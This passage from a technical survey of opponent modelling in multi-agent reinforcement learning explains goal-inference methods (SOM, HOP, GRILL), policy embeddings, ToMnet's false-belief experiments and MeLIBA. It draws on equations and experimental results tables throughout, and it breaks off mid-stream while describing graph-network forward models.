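A simplified version without noise or memory shows that the weight on a goal is not the probability that the other agent has that goal. Let $w$ be the weight on goal A, and suppose the network's probability of moving left is $0.3 + 0.5w$. With a temperature of 1 and Raileanu and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1, ten updates after the first left move raise $w$ from 0.5 to about 0.61, and ten more after the second raise it to about 0.69. Twenty updates on the first move alone would raise it to the same value, with only half as much evidence.

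The agent's policy also receives the same vector for A whether $w$ is 0.61 or 0.99, so it cannot learn to hedge when the evidence is weak.

Exact Bayesian inference would be practical with lists this short. The three games below have between three and five goals, so the agent could run the network once per goal after each move and multiply the likelihoods, which would take fewer passes than ten rounds of gradient descent. Gradient descent makes more sense when the list is too long to check every goal.

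### Coins, recipes and doors

Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with four other agents. One received the other player's true goal as an input, as an upper reference point. Another had no model of the other player. A third had an extra output that predicted the other player's next action. The last, adapted from DRON without the hand-made features, used a separate network to predict that action and passed the network's hidden vector to the policy.

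In the coin game, two partners move around an 8-by-8 grid with four coins in each of three colours. Each partner has its own colour, and each gets ten moves. Both receive the same reward at the end:

$$R = n_{\text{own}}^2 + n_{\text{partner}}^2 - n_{\text{neither}}^2,$$

where each $n$ counts the coins of one kind that the pair collected. Taking all twelve coins would earn 16, while taking only the eight useful ones would earn 32.

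SOM earned more than the other three agents without access to the true goal. It collected clearly more coins of its partner's colour than of the useless colour, but fewer than of its own. The agent that knew the true goal collected its own and its partner's colours equally.

The two action-predicting agents correctly predicted about 50% of their partner's moves, compared with 20% for random guessing among five actions. Yet they collected as many useless coins as coins of their partner's colour, just like the agent with no model. **They could predict many of their partner's actions without using its goal.** One possible reason is that a partner's next step often depends on its position and the nearby coins, so a network can predict it fairly well without identifying the partner's colour.

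The comparison is uneven, though, because SOM starts with the list of possible goals and a ready-made input for the partner's goal, and the action predictors have neither. Some of SOM's advantage may come from this extra information rather than from reusing its own policy. A better control would use the same list but infer the goal with a separately trained network.

In the competitive recipe game, two players collect items on a 4-by-6 grid, and each needs three items for its recipe. One might need two suns and a star while the other needs two stars and a moon. The grid has only two stars, so at most one player can finish. A player gets a reward of 1 for completing its recipe and a penalty of 0.1 for each unneeded item it collects. SOM won about 75–80% of games against each of the three baselines, which won about 15–20%. It lost by a large margin to the agent that knew its opponent's recipe.

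In the door game, five goals lie behind five doors, and each door stays open only while somebody stands on its switch. Both players receive a reward of 3 when either reaches its goal, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. One player must therefore infer the other's goal and go to the matching switch. SOM again outperformed the other agents that weren't given the true goal, but by a smaller margin than in the other games. It can interpret a partner heading for a door only after it has learned to head for doors itself, and it also has to learn to stand on the right switch.

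Across the games, SOM inferred the right goal in about 60–80% of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted an inference as correct only if the guess stayed right until the end. In the coin and recipe games, about 80% of the correct guesses came within the first five steps, while those in the door game took longer. The recipe figures are less impressive than they look, because each recipe shares an ingredient with only two others, so a player who knew that the two players' recipes always overlap could guess right about half the time.

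Increasing the number of updates per move from one to five raised performance in the coin game by 6.9%. Going from ten to twenty added less than 0.45%. These updates make SOM slower to train than the baselines.

### When the other agent is different

SOM never needs to be told the other player's true goal, even in training. Its other requirements are demanding:

- The agent must see the whole state, so that it can describe the situation from the other player's position.
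- It must observe the other player's actions during use as well as in training, unlike DPIQN.
- The designer must supply a complete list of possible goals.
- The other player must act roughly as the agent would if it had the same goal.

*We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) makes the last assumption too, written as $\pi^i(s) \approx \pi^j(s)$, and also assumes that the two agents share a reward function. SOM allows the agents' goals to differ but still relies on their policies being similar.

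In the two-goal example, the other player might want B but prefer a route that begins on the left, so that it moves left 80% of the time. In ten moves, it might go left eight times and right twice. Under the agent's own policy, those moves make A about 209 times as likely as B. Watching for longer makes the error worse. In this example, the evidence will eventually favour the wrong goal whenever a player that wants B moves left more than about 56% of the time. Exact Bayesian inference would fail in the same way, because the likelihoods are wrong.

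An agent's mistakes can also mislead an observer that infers goals with its own policy. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes a puzzle in which an agent wants a red gem behind locked doors. It locks itself out by using a key on the first door before collecting two others that it needed. People watching recognised the goal as soon as the door opened, even though they knew the agent could no longer reach the gem. A policy that plays the puzzle well would give this move a low probability if the red gem were the goal, so an observer relying on that policy could easily infer that the agent wanted another gem.

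SOM's experiments test the assumption only lightly. In the coin and door games, all players learn by the same method. In the recipe game, SOM starts from a pretrained copy of the agent that doesn't model others, so it initially behaves much like one of its opponents. Raileanu and colleagues left unfamiliar partners, and partners unlike the agent, to future work.

Two studies tested a related method more directly. Bianco and Ognibene (2022), in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, trained a separate prediction network on records of an agent's own behaviour. The agent searches an 11-by-11 grid for a target among three identical distractors and can see only the 5-by-5 area around it. Given a few of the agent's steps, the network identified the target up to 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

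Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, then cut the observed agents' planning budget from 250 simulated samples to as few as 5, and varied their speed from 0.75 to 1.25 times the original. Accuracy stayed fairly high for moderately weaker planners but fell as the agents became more different. Slowing the agents made them harder to predict, but speeding them up did not. Bianco and colleagues conclude that similarity matters less than researchers had thought. But the altered agents still looked for the same kind of target with the same planning algorithm, so the result is little evidence about agents with other habits.

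These studies also show that an observer can make mistakes by assuming that other agents see what it sees. Bianco and Ognibene trained some networks to predict both the target and the agent's belief about where it was. When the agent could not yet see its target, a network trained this way on 15 maps predicted the target correctly 58% of the time, compared with 51% without belief prediction.

An observer can avoid assuming that other agents act as it would by learning from their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) trains an observer this way, on many agents with different rewards.

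### Later methods that keep a goal list

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses true Bayesian inference over a fixed list of possibilities. Its agents prepare food together in a grid kitchen, and the recipe determines the sub-tasks, such as taking a tomato to a knife. Each agent keeps a probability for every way of dividing the sub-tasks among the cooks. A planner estimates how useful each action would be for a sub-task, $Q(s,a)$, and the method gives the action a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$. After each action it observes, the agent updates its probabilities for the divisions by Bayes' rule.

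The setting $\beta$ controls how competent the agent assumes the others to be. At zero, the agent treats their moves as random, and at very high values it treats them as perfect. The setting allows for occasional mistakes, but not for a cook who consistently works differently.

The table shows the average number of steps to finish a dish, with a limit of 100. The full method's prior favours sub-tasks that are quick to complete.

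| | Two cooks of the same kind | Three cooks of the same kind | Paired with a different kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Uniform prior, with updating | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Informed prior, no updating | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| No inference about others | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

With two cooks of the same kind, the prior over the partner's sub-task matters much more than learning from the partner's actions, which saves only 2.3 steps. This learning helps more with three cooks. With a different kind of partner, the three versions that reason about others perform similarly, and the half-step gap between the first two is within the margin of error. Inferring a partner's sub-task clearly helps, but much of the benefit comes from a sensible first guess.

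Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, keep the list but drop the assumption that others resemble the agent. Their method, HOP, trains a separate network to predict what co-players do under each goal. It labels their recorded actions with the goals they went on to reach. During an episode, the agent updates its belief $b(g)$ about a co-player's goal after each action:

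$$b_{t+1}(g) \propto b_t(g)\, \pi_\omega(a_t \mid s_t, g),$$

where $\pi_\omega$ is the learned model of co-players. Between episodes, it adjusts the belief with which it will start the next one:

$$b_{\text{new}}(g) = \alpha\, b_{\text{old}}(g) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}[g \text{ was the last goal}].$$

Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.95 when the agent meets new co-players. If the agent starts out 90% sure that a co-player hunts stags, and the co-player then hunts hares for 20 episodes in a row, the agent's starting belief in stags falls to about 32%.

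HOP then samples goals for the co-players from these beliefs, searches ahead under each sample and averages the values of its own actions across the samples. It can therefore take its uncertainty about their goals into account, unlike SOM, which commits to one goal.

The main test is a hunting game for four players. A stag is worth 10 but takes at least two hunters to catch, and they share the reward. A player can catch a hare alone for 1. Huang and colleagues placed one HOP agent with three unfamiliar co-players for 2,400 steps and scored the last 600. The table shows results for the version with two stags and four hares, where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the score of an agent that trained at length against the same co-players.

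| Co-players | HOP | No update within episodes | No update between episodes | No goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C agents | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Always hunt stags | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Always hunt hares | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The version without goals has the same planner but predicts actions directly from the state. Its lower scores suggest that goals make it easier to adapt from little experience, since the agent can revise its belief about which of two goals another agent has faster than it can retrain a network. Goals help only slightly against hare hunters, where every version of the agent does badly. In a version of the game with only one stag, HOP scored 0.51 against three hare hunters, while an ordinary A3C agent scored 1.00 because it had already learned to hunt hares.

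HOP still needs the full state and the co-players' actions during use. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody must define the goals for each new environment.

Even a complete list of possible goals doesn't help if every goal leads to the same behaviour. If both goals in the earlier example made a left move equally likely, seeing a left move wouldn't help identify the agent's goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) addresses this by having a robot steer the interaction towards situations where a person's choice reveals the most about their goal. The robot combines this steering with a Bayesian estimate of the person's strategy.

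### Doing without the list

Recent methods replace the list of goal labels. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues learn embeddings instead, and other researchers represent a subgoal as a future state. Petran and Edelkamp use partial observations to predict a map of where the opponent is heading.

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, stay closer to SOM by learning the list of goals from recordings. They cut the recordings into stretches in which an agent pursues one goal. Without being given the goals, an encoder assigns each stretch a discrete label, and decoders use the label to predict the agent's actions and final observation. The action decoder then becomes a policy for pursuing any labelled goal, and reinforcement learning trains a second policy to choose among the labels.

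Taylor-Davies and colleagues keep part of SOM's assumption in this method, GRILL. They assume that all agents pursue a given goal in the same way and differ only in which goals they choose. But GRILL uses the labels to select its own goals, and it observes a noisy signal of what its partner wants instead of inferring a label for the partner. A variant also predicts the partner's actions and gives the resulting embedding to the policy that chooses goals.

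In a fruit-collecting game, the variant's average return was 5.5% higher than GRILL's when the signal was fairly clear, 95.2% higher when it was very noisy, and 142.6% higher when there was no signal. Action prediction can therefore help an agent respond to a partner's hidden goal, although it did not help in the coin game. One difference is that GRILL's policy already has the skills to pursue each goal and only has to choose one, which may make information about the partner easier to use. The experiments cover only two agents with full observability, and the method needs recordings that somebody can divide by goal.

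Language models can also propose candidate goals. *AutoToM* (2025) uses one to generate hypotheses about an agent's mental state and to estimate how likely the observed behaviour is under each, then applies Bayesian inference. It outperformed its baselines at answering questions about what agents think and want, but it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and its likelihood estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. According to *MetaMind* (2026), most methods of inferring mental states, including some that use language models, still need to know the number and roles of the agents in advance.

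*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) infers goals from conversation, so a person can express a goal that no designer anticipated. This method suits an assistant better than a competitor, since people have little reason to tell a competitor what they want.

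## Summarising a policy from recorded episodes

A network can learn how an agent behaves from records of its play, even without a list of goals. The main encoder-decoder designs differ in which episodes the encoder receives and in whether the embedding keeps changing during play.

### Encoding one episode to predict another

Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, start with recorded episodes of $n$ agents. For agent $i$, the set $E_i$ holds only that agent's own observations and actions. A small network $g_\theta$ turns each observation-action pair into a vector, and the encoder averages these vectors over the episode $e$:

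$$f_\theta(e) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_\theta(o_t, a_t).$$

Averaging discards the order of events. This does little harm if an agent's policy depends only on its current observation. Grover and colleagues consider only such policies and leave policies with memory to future work.

The decoder is a policy network that takes the embedding as an extra input. A single decoder imitates all the agents, and the embedding tells it which one to imitate. Training maximises

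$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{e_1, e_2}\Big[\sum_{(o,a)\in e_1}\log \pi_{\phi,\theta}\big(a \mid o, f_\theta(e_2)\big)\Big],$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are two different episodes from $E_i$. The encoder summarises $e_2$, and the decoder uses the summary to predict every action in $e_1$. This is action reconstruction again, except that the input and the target come from different episodes.

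If the network used the same episode to compute the embedding and to test the decoder's predictions, the embedding could encode details specific to that episode. Suppose a wrestler circles left throughout a bout because its rival happens to stand on that side. An embedding that recorded "circled left" would help the decoder predict the actions in that bout, but would contain little information about how the wrestler fights in general. A large enough embedding could even store the actions themselves for the decoder to copy. When the decoder has to predict a different bout, perhaps against a different rival, the embedding helps only if it describes something the two bouts have in common.

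### Separating the agents

Imitation alone does not require the embeddings of different agents to be far apart. Grover and colleagues therefore add a triplet loss, which compares three episodes at a time: a reference episode $e_*$ and a positive episode $e_+$ from the same agent, and a negative episode $e_-$ from another agent. If $d_+$ is the distance between the embeddings of $e_*$ and $e_+$, and $d_-$ is the distance between those of $e_*$ and $e_-$, the loss is

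$$d_\theta(e_+, e_-, e_*) = \big(1 + \exp(d_- - d_+)\big)^{-2}.$$

With $d_+ = 1$ and $d_- = 3$, the loss is 0.01. It is 0.25 when the two distances are equal and 0.78 when they are swapped. Reducing the loss pulls episodes of the same agent together and pushes other agents' episodes away.

The full objective, which training maximises, subtracts the triplet loss from the imitation term:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{e_+, e_*}\Big[\sum_{(o,a)\in e_+}\log \pi_{\phi,\theta}\big(a \mid o, f_\theta(e_*)\big) - \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}_{e_-}\big[d_\theta(e_+, e_-, e_*)\big]\Big].$$

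The weight $\lambda$ sets how much separation counts. Grover and colleagues tried four values between 0.01 and 0.5 and chose the one that performed best on held-out data. Neither term requires rewards or strategy-type labels, but both require episodes to be grouped by agent.

### New pairings and new agents

An encoder might work only for the agents in its training data. Grover and colleagues distinguish weak generalisation, where two agents from that data interact for the first time, from strong generalisation, where the agents are new.

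They tested both in RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game for four-legged robots. They trained 25 wrestlers and recorded ten bouts between every pair. For weak generalisation, the encoder trained on about 60% of the pairings. For strong generalisation, it trained on bouts among 15 of the wrestlers and was tested on bouts among five others.

The clustering ratio in the table is the average distance between embeddings of the same agent divided by the average distance between embeddings of different agents, so lower is better. For outcome prediction, a classifier predicted a win, loss or draw from both wrestlers' embeddings.

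| Training objective | Clustering, new pairings | Clustering, new agents | Outcome accuracy, new pairings | Outcome accuracy, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Triplet loss | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The embeddings separated new wrestlers about as well as familiar ones, but outcome accuracy was 0.11 to 0.17 lower for the new wrestlers, with the largest drop under the combined objective. An embedding can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar agent from others without supporting good predictions about it. Five wrestlers with ten bouts per pair make only 100 test bouts, so the differences between the three objectives on new agents could easily be chance. The drop itself is less likely to be chance because it occurred with all three objectives.

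Imitation alone also produced tighter clusters than the triplet loss alone, even though the triplet loss trains the encoder to do exactly this.

Grover and colleagues then tested whether the embeddings help an agent learn to wrestle. They trained new agents against five opponents from the pool and tested them against five others. Some agents received the opponent's embedding as an extra input. All the agents learned to win nearly every bout against their training opponents. Against the other five, agents with embeddings won more often than those without, and embeddings from the combined objective worked best. Supplying a different opponent's embedding lowered the win rate, which is good evidence that the policies were using the embeddings.

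Embeddings also worked better when they came from old bouts between the opponents than when they came from the opponent's recent bouts with the learning agent. Grover and colleagues suspect that opponents behaved differently against the learning agent in ways that the encoder failed to capture. This is a difficulty in practice, because an agent's own past encounters may be the only records it has.

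Finally, the new agents wrestled each other, so the encoder had to embed agents it had not been trained on. Agents with combined embeddings won 67% of their bouts against agents without embeddings.

The second environment, ParticleWorld, is cooperative. A speaker sees the colour of a target landmark and sends a short binary message to a listener, which has to move to the target, one of three landmarks. Grover and colleagues made the speakers differ by blocking one or two of their seven message bits, and trained each listener with two speakers, so the listeners learned different codes. New agents were much harder to separate here. With the combined objective, the clustering ratio rose from 0.54 for new pairings to 0.85 for new listeners, close to 1, where embeddings carry no information about identity.

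The embeddings still helped a new speaker adapt its messages. The rewards are negative because they depend on the listener's final distance from the target:

| Speaker | Training listeners | New listeners |
|---|---|---|
| No embedding | −11.66 | −18.99 |
| Imitation | −11.68 | −17.75 |
| Triplet loss | −11.68 | −17.68 |
| Both | −11.77 | −17.20 |

The combined embedding closed about a quarter of the gap between familiar and new listeners. To get even this result, Grover and colleagues kept only the 14 best-performing listeners, because no speaker learned anything useful when it trained with all 28.

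### Recognising an opponent and beating it

In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an embedding that identifies an opponent also shows how to play against it. They rebuilt Grover and colleagues' encoder for small games with hidden information and compared it with a contrastive encoder, which is trained only to give similar embeddings to trajectories from the same policy and dissimilar ones to trajectories from different policies.

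The recognition test was to pick the right agent out of 500. The payoff test was to predict a match's result from both players' embeddings, scored by how much the error fell compared with always predicting the average.

| | Grover and colleagues' encoder | Contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, Kuhn poker | 25.7% | 47.9% |
| Recognition, Leduc poker | 38.9% | 57.8% |
| Reduction in payoff error, Kuhn poker | 51.6% | 47.2% |
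| Reduction in payoff error, Leduc poker | 18.7% | 8.6% |

The contrastive encoder was much better at recognition, but the older encoder was better at predicting payoffs. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because imitation trains the embedding to describe action probabilities, which determine the payoffs.

Next, they used the embeddings to choose a counter-strategy from a library of 450 agents. For each new opponent, they found similar agents in the library and picked the strategy that had done best against those. In Liar's Dice, always choosing the strategy with the best average record earned 0.343 per game, and a perfect choice for each opponent would have earned 0.538. Choosing with the contrastive embeddings earned 0.351, which closed about 4% of that gap. Grover and colleagues' encoder gave all agents such similar embeddings that it did no better than always choosing the strategy with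 the best average record.

This is compatible with the wrestling results, because Grover and colleagues trained a policy to use the embeddings, whereas Wang and colleagues relied on agents with similar embeddings having similar weaknesses. The 500 agents were also untrained networks with random parameters, so results from them may not carry over to competent opponents.

### Character and mental state

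A summary of past episodes cannot show what an agent has seen or done in the current one. *Machine Theory of Mind*, by Rabinowitz and colleagues, therefore uses two embeddings in its Theory of Mind network, ToMnet. The network predicts an agent's behaviour but takes no actions itself.

A character network processes each past episode $\tau_j$ separately and adds up the results. A mental state network then processes the current episode up to the previous step, together with the character embedding:

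$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j} f_\theta(\tau_j), \qquad e_{\text{mental}} = g_\phi(\tau_{0:t-1},\, e_{\text{char}}).$$

A prediction network combines both embeddings with the current state to predict the agent's next action, the objects the agent will have collected by the end of the episode, and the squares it will visit. Training gives equal weight to the errors in the three predictions. The character embedding stays fixed during the episode, while the mental state embedding changes from step to step.

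ToMnet trains on many different agents, so that it learns what agents tend to do and how to update its predictions from a few observations of a new one. An experiment with random agents shows why the training population matters. Each agent chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, each agent nearly always chose the same action, while in another the probabilities were more even. After one observed move, exact Bayesian inference would give about a 96% chance of the same move next time in the first population, but only about 25% in the second. ToMnet came close to these exact answers when tested on the kind of population it had trained on, and did worse on the other.

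A harder experiment used agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each had to reach a subgoal in an 11-by-11 maze and then collect its preferred object out of four. Some agents were blind but had a memory, some saw the surrounding 5-by-5 area but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet was trained on 120 agents and tested on 120 new ones. The errors in the table are averages of $-\log q$, so assigning equal probability to each of the five actions would give an action error of 1.61.

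| Embeddings used | Action error, training agents | Action error, new agents | Object error, new agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.36 |
| Character only | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Mental state only | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The character embedding accounts for most of the improvement in predicting objects, as one would expect if each agent has a lasting preference. Both embeddings help to predict the next action. The full network's action error rose to 2.02, worse than guessing, when it received embeddings from the wrong agents.

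The full network did almost as well on new agents as on familiar ones, unlike Grover and colleagues' outcome classifier. But the new agents were easy cases of strong generalisation, because they had the same senses, memories and possible preferences as the training agents and differed mainly in the random starting point of their own training.

ToMnet could also find groups that nobody had labelled. When Rabinowitz and colleagues added a penalty that limited how much information the embeddings could hold, the agents with sight but no memory fell into two clusters. Agents in one cluster followed walls clockwise and those in the other anticlockwise, a difference the researchers had not known about.

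### False beliefs

The two embeddings let ToMnet model an agent that is wrong about the world. Psychologists study this ability in children with the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts an object away and leaves, and somebody moves it while she is gone. A child who understands that Sally now has a false belief will expect her to look where she left it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the test in their maze. An agent with a 5-by-5 view passes its preferred object on the way to a subgoal. When it reaches the subgoal, the objects sometimes swap places. If the preferred object's old location is within two squares, the agent can see that the object has gone and is much less likely to turn back. If the location is further away, the agent heads back as it would have without the swap.

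ToMnet receives the whole maze, including swaps that the agent cannot see. To be accurate, its predictions of the agent's behaviour must not depend on those unseen swaps. ToMnet largely met this requirement, predicting strong reactions to nearby swaps and weak ones to distant swaps. However, it did not learn a sharp limit to the agent's vision, and it still predicted some reaction to swaps just out of view.

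This result may not mean that ToMnet represents beliefs. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin (in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) attribute the success of a similar network to pattern recognition. They note that about 10% of the training data contained false-belief scenarios, but they give no figures for their own tests. Rabinowitz and colleagues had already removed all swaps from ToMnet's training data, and its predictions followed the same pattern, so memorised examples of swaps cannot explain the result.

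ToMnet may instead have learned a simpler rule, that an agent's next move depends mostly on nearby squares and on what it passed earlier. That rule would produce the right predictions in this maze without a separate representation of what the agent believes. *Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that training prompts the observer to attend to one kind of question, what the agent will do next. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) makes the test harder by spreading the hidden information over several steps that the observer has to keep track of.

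Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to output an agent's beliefs explicitly, as a probability for each possible location of each object. The training labels came from an extra output in each agent's network, which gave the agent's beliefs about where the objects were. ToMnet learned to predict that agents with narrower fields of view would hold false beliefs more often. The researchers acknowledge that this approach is unlikely to scale, because real agents seldom provide a record of their beliefs.

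Predicting beliefs is also different from reasoning with them. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) argues that a model without explicit beliefs and desires cannot predict what an agent would do if its beliefs changed, and proposes representing beliefs and desires as separate variables.

### An embedding that includes uncertainty

ToMnet only observes other agents, although *ToMCAT* (2025) later gave similar networks to agents that act in teams. An agent that acts must choose what to do while still unsure what kind of agent it is facing. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents MeLIBA, which was designed for this situation.

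MeLIBA is designed to approximate a Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the highest expected return given the agent's beliefs about the other agents. Such a policy sometimes gives up immediate reward to gain information that is useful later in the episode. It must therefore take into account how uncertain the agent's beliefs are.

The encoder is part of a variational autoencoder, so it outputs a probability distribution over vectors rather than the single vector an ordinary encoder outputs. The distribution is a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_t$ and a spread $\sigma_t$ for each number in the vector. During training, the decoder receives random samples from this distribution.

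As in ToMnet, the embedding has a permanent part $m$ for character and a changing part $m_t$ for mental state. Earlier layers of the encoder produce $m$ and deeper layers produce $m_t$, which makes the autoencoder hierarchical. The decoder has a memory, so the mental state it uses can change as it predicts further ahead.

Write $z = (m, m_t)$ for the whole embedding, $A$ for the other agent's actions from step $t$ to the end of the episode, and $\tau_{:t}$ for the controlled agent's experience so far. Training should make the recorded actions probable, but computing $\log p(A \mid s_t)$ would mean averaging over every possible $z$. The encoder's distribution $q(z \mid \tau_{:t})$ offers a way round this:

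$$\log p(A \mid s_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p(A \mid s_t, z)\, p(z \mid s_t)}{q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(A \mid s_t, z)\, p(z \mid s_t)}{q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\right].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Zintgraf and colleagues split it into two terms and use the encoder's previous output as the prior $p(z \mid s_t)$:

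$$\text{ELBO}_t = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \tau_{:t})}\big[\log p(A \mid s_t, z)\big]}_{\text{prediction}} - \underbrace{\text{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(z \mid \tau_{:t-1})\big)}_{\text{change in belief}}.$$

The prediction term is high when samples from the encoder's distribution let the decoder predict the other agent's remaining actions. In training, the completed episode provides those actions. The decoder also receives the recorded state at each later step, so it does not have to predict those states.

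The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the previous one. It is zero if nothing has changed. At the start of an episode, each number in the embedding has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If one observation moves a number to mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the divergence is

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{0.5^2 + 1^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.82.$$

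Zintgraf and colleagues multiply this term by 0.05 in their experiments, so the penalty is about 0.04. The change improves the overall objective only if it improves the prediction term by more than this penalty. As a result, the encoder's belief changes only when an observation helps to predict the other agent.

The policy receives the embedding's mean and spread as well as the state, $\pi^1(a^1_t \mid s_t, \mu_t, \sigma_t)$. It can therefore act differently depending on how certain the estimate is, which SOM's single guessed goal does not allow. The objective adds the ELBO terms to the expected return, but in the experiments the policy loss does not update the encoder, which learns from prediction alone.

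### Chicken and treasure

The first test was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 1 point. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. If neither swerves, both get −1. The opponent followed one of three rules, swerving after the controlled agent had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. An agent that knows the rule can collect 8 points every second, third or fourth round.

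Over 13 rounds, MeLIBA learned the best strategy: swerve until the opponent's behaviour reveals its rule, then exploit it. The embedding had two numbers, and their roles were easy to see. The permanent number separated the three opponents within a step or two of their behaviour diverging, and the changing number tracked how many swerves had occurred. The spread was wide at first and narrowed with more evidence.

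However, a policy with memory and no opponent model also learned the best strategy quickly. A version of MeLIBA with only the permanent part failed because its decoder had no memory and could not represent an opponent that keeps count.

The second test was a treasure hunt on a 10-by-10 grid, where two agents collected coins of two colours and took them to matching banks. Some partners always preferred one colour, some always preferred the other, and some alternated. The controlled agent did best when it avoided the colour its partner was collecting.

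| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| MeLIBA and two methods with only a permanent embedding | 10.0–10.2 |
| Policy with memory, no prediction | 7.7 |
| Policy that does not adapt | 1.3 |

Prediction clearly helped in this game. A simple classifier could identify the partner's type accurately from MeLIBA's embedding, but less accurately from the memory of the policy trained without prediction. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the type is hard to learn from reward alone because the reward carries little information about it.

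The experiments provide much weaker evidence for representing uncertainty. LIOM, an earlier method by Papoudakis and Albrecht that is also in the top row, gives the policy a random sample from the encoder's distribution instead of its mean and spread. It did as well as MeLIBA in the treasure hunt but badly in Chicken. Zintgraf and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the noise that sampling adds to such a small embedding, and partly to a decoder that cannot represent opponents with memory. A fairer test would compare a policy given only the mean with one given both the mean and the spread.

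In later tests in *JaxAHT* (2026), MeLIBA did much better than an ordinary policy in a cooking game, about the same in foraging, and worse in a small version of the card game Hanabi.

### What each encoder must be given

All three designs need data about the modelled agent after training, but they need different data from different episodes.

| | Grover and colleagues | ToMnet | MeLIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
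| Encoder input, in training and in use | The modelled agent's observations and actions | The state and the modelled agent's actions | The state, all agents' actions and the controlled agent's rewards |
| Source of the input | An earlier episode | Earlier episodes and the current one so far | The current episode so far |
| Extra data in training | Observations and actions from another episode of the same agent, and episodes of other agents | The agent's next action, later positions and collected objects | Later states and actions from the same episode |

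Grover and colleagues' encoder needs the other agent's own observations and actions, but not the full state. In RoboSumo, these include the robot's readings of its own velocities and the forces at eight joints. A rival observes only the positions of the robot's body, so the encoder would need the robot's own log. The system must also recognise that the current opponent is the one in the recording. Once it has the embedding, it needs no further data about that opponent during the bout, but it cannot detect a change of tactics.

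ToMnet never receives the modelled agent's observations, so it must infer from behaviour what the agent can see. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose to give the observer a full view of states and actions in their experiments. Their formal definition also allows a partial or noisy view of both, but they did not test one. The false-belief test, however, requires the observer to see something the agent misses. Past episodes are optional in principle, since the character embedding can start at zero, but without them the network can draw only on the current episode and on what agents in general tend to do.

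In MeLIBA, Zintgraf and colleagues define the problem so that states and actions are fully observable, but their test games did not strictly require the encoder to take actions as input. In Chicken, as in rock-paper-scissors, the controlled agent's own payoff reveals the opponent's move. In the treasure hunt, the partner's successive positions reveal nearly all its moves. An encoder without action inputs might therefore have done just as well in these games, though training would still have required the actions as targets.

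Zintgraf and colleagues' method needs the other agent's observations at test time, and they list removing this requirement as future work. LIOM had already made some progress on this with an encoder that relies on the controlled agent's local information.

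## Predicting several agents at once with graph networks

Both ToMnet and Grover and colleagues' encoder describe one agent at a time. In a group, an agent's next move often depends on what the others are doing, and the size of the group may change. A graph network can handle both, because it works on a set of things and the relations between them. *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (Tacchetti, Song and colleagues, 2018) used one to predict the next action of every agent in a game.

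### From a game to a graph

A graph consists of vertices and the edges that connect them. In a Relational Forward Model (RFM), every agent and every object in the game is a vertex. A vertex's attributes are its position, its type (such as agent or apple), its state (such as available or collected) and, for an agent, its last action. A directed edge runs from each object to each agent, and from each agent to every other agent. The edges start without attributes, so the input doesn't indicate which relations matter.

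One block of the network updates the edges first, then the vertices, then a vector $u$ that describes the graph as a whole:

$$e'_k = \phi^e(e_k, v_{r_k}, v_{s_k}, u)$$

$$v'_i = \phi^v\Big(\sum_{k:\, r_k = i} e'_k,\; v_i,\; u\Big)$$

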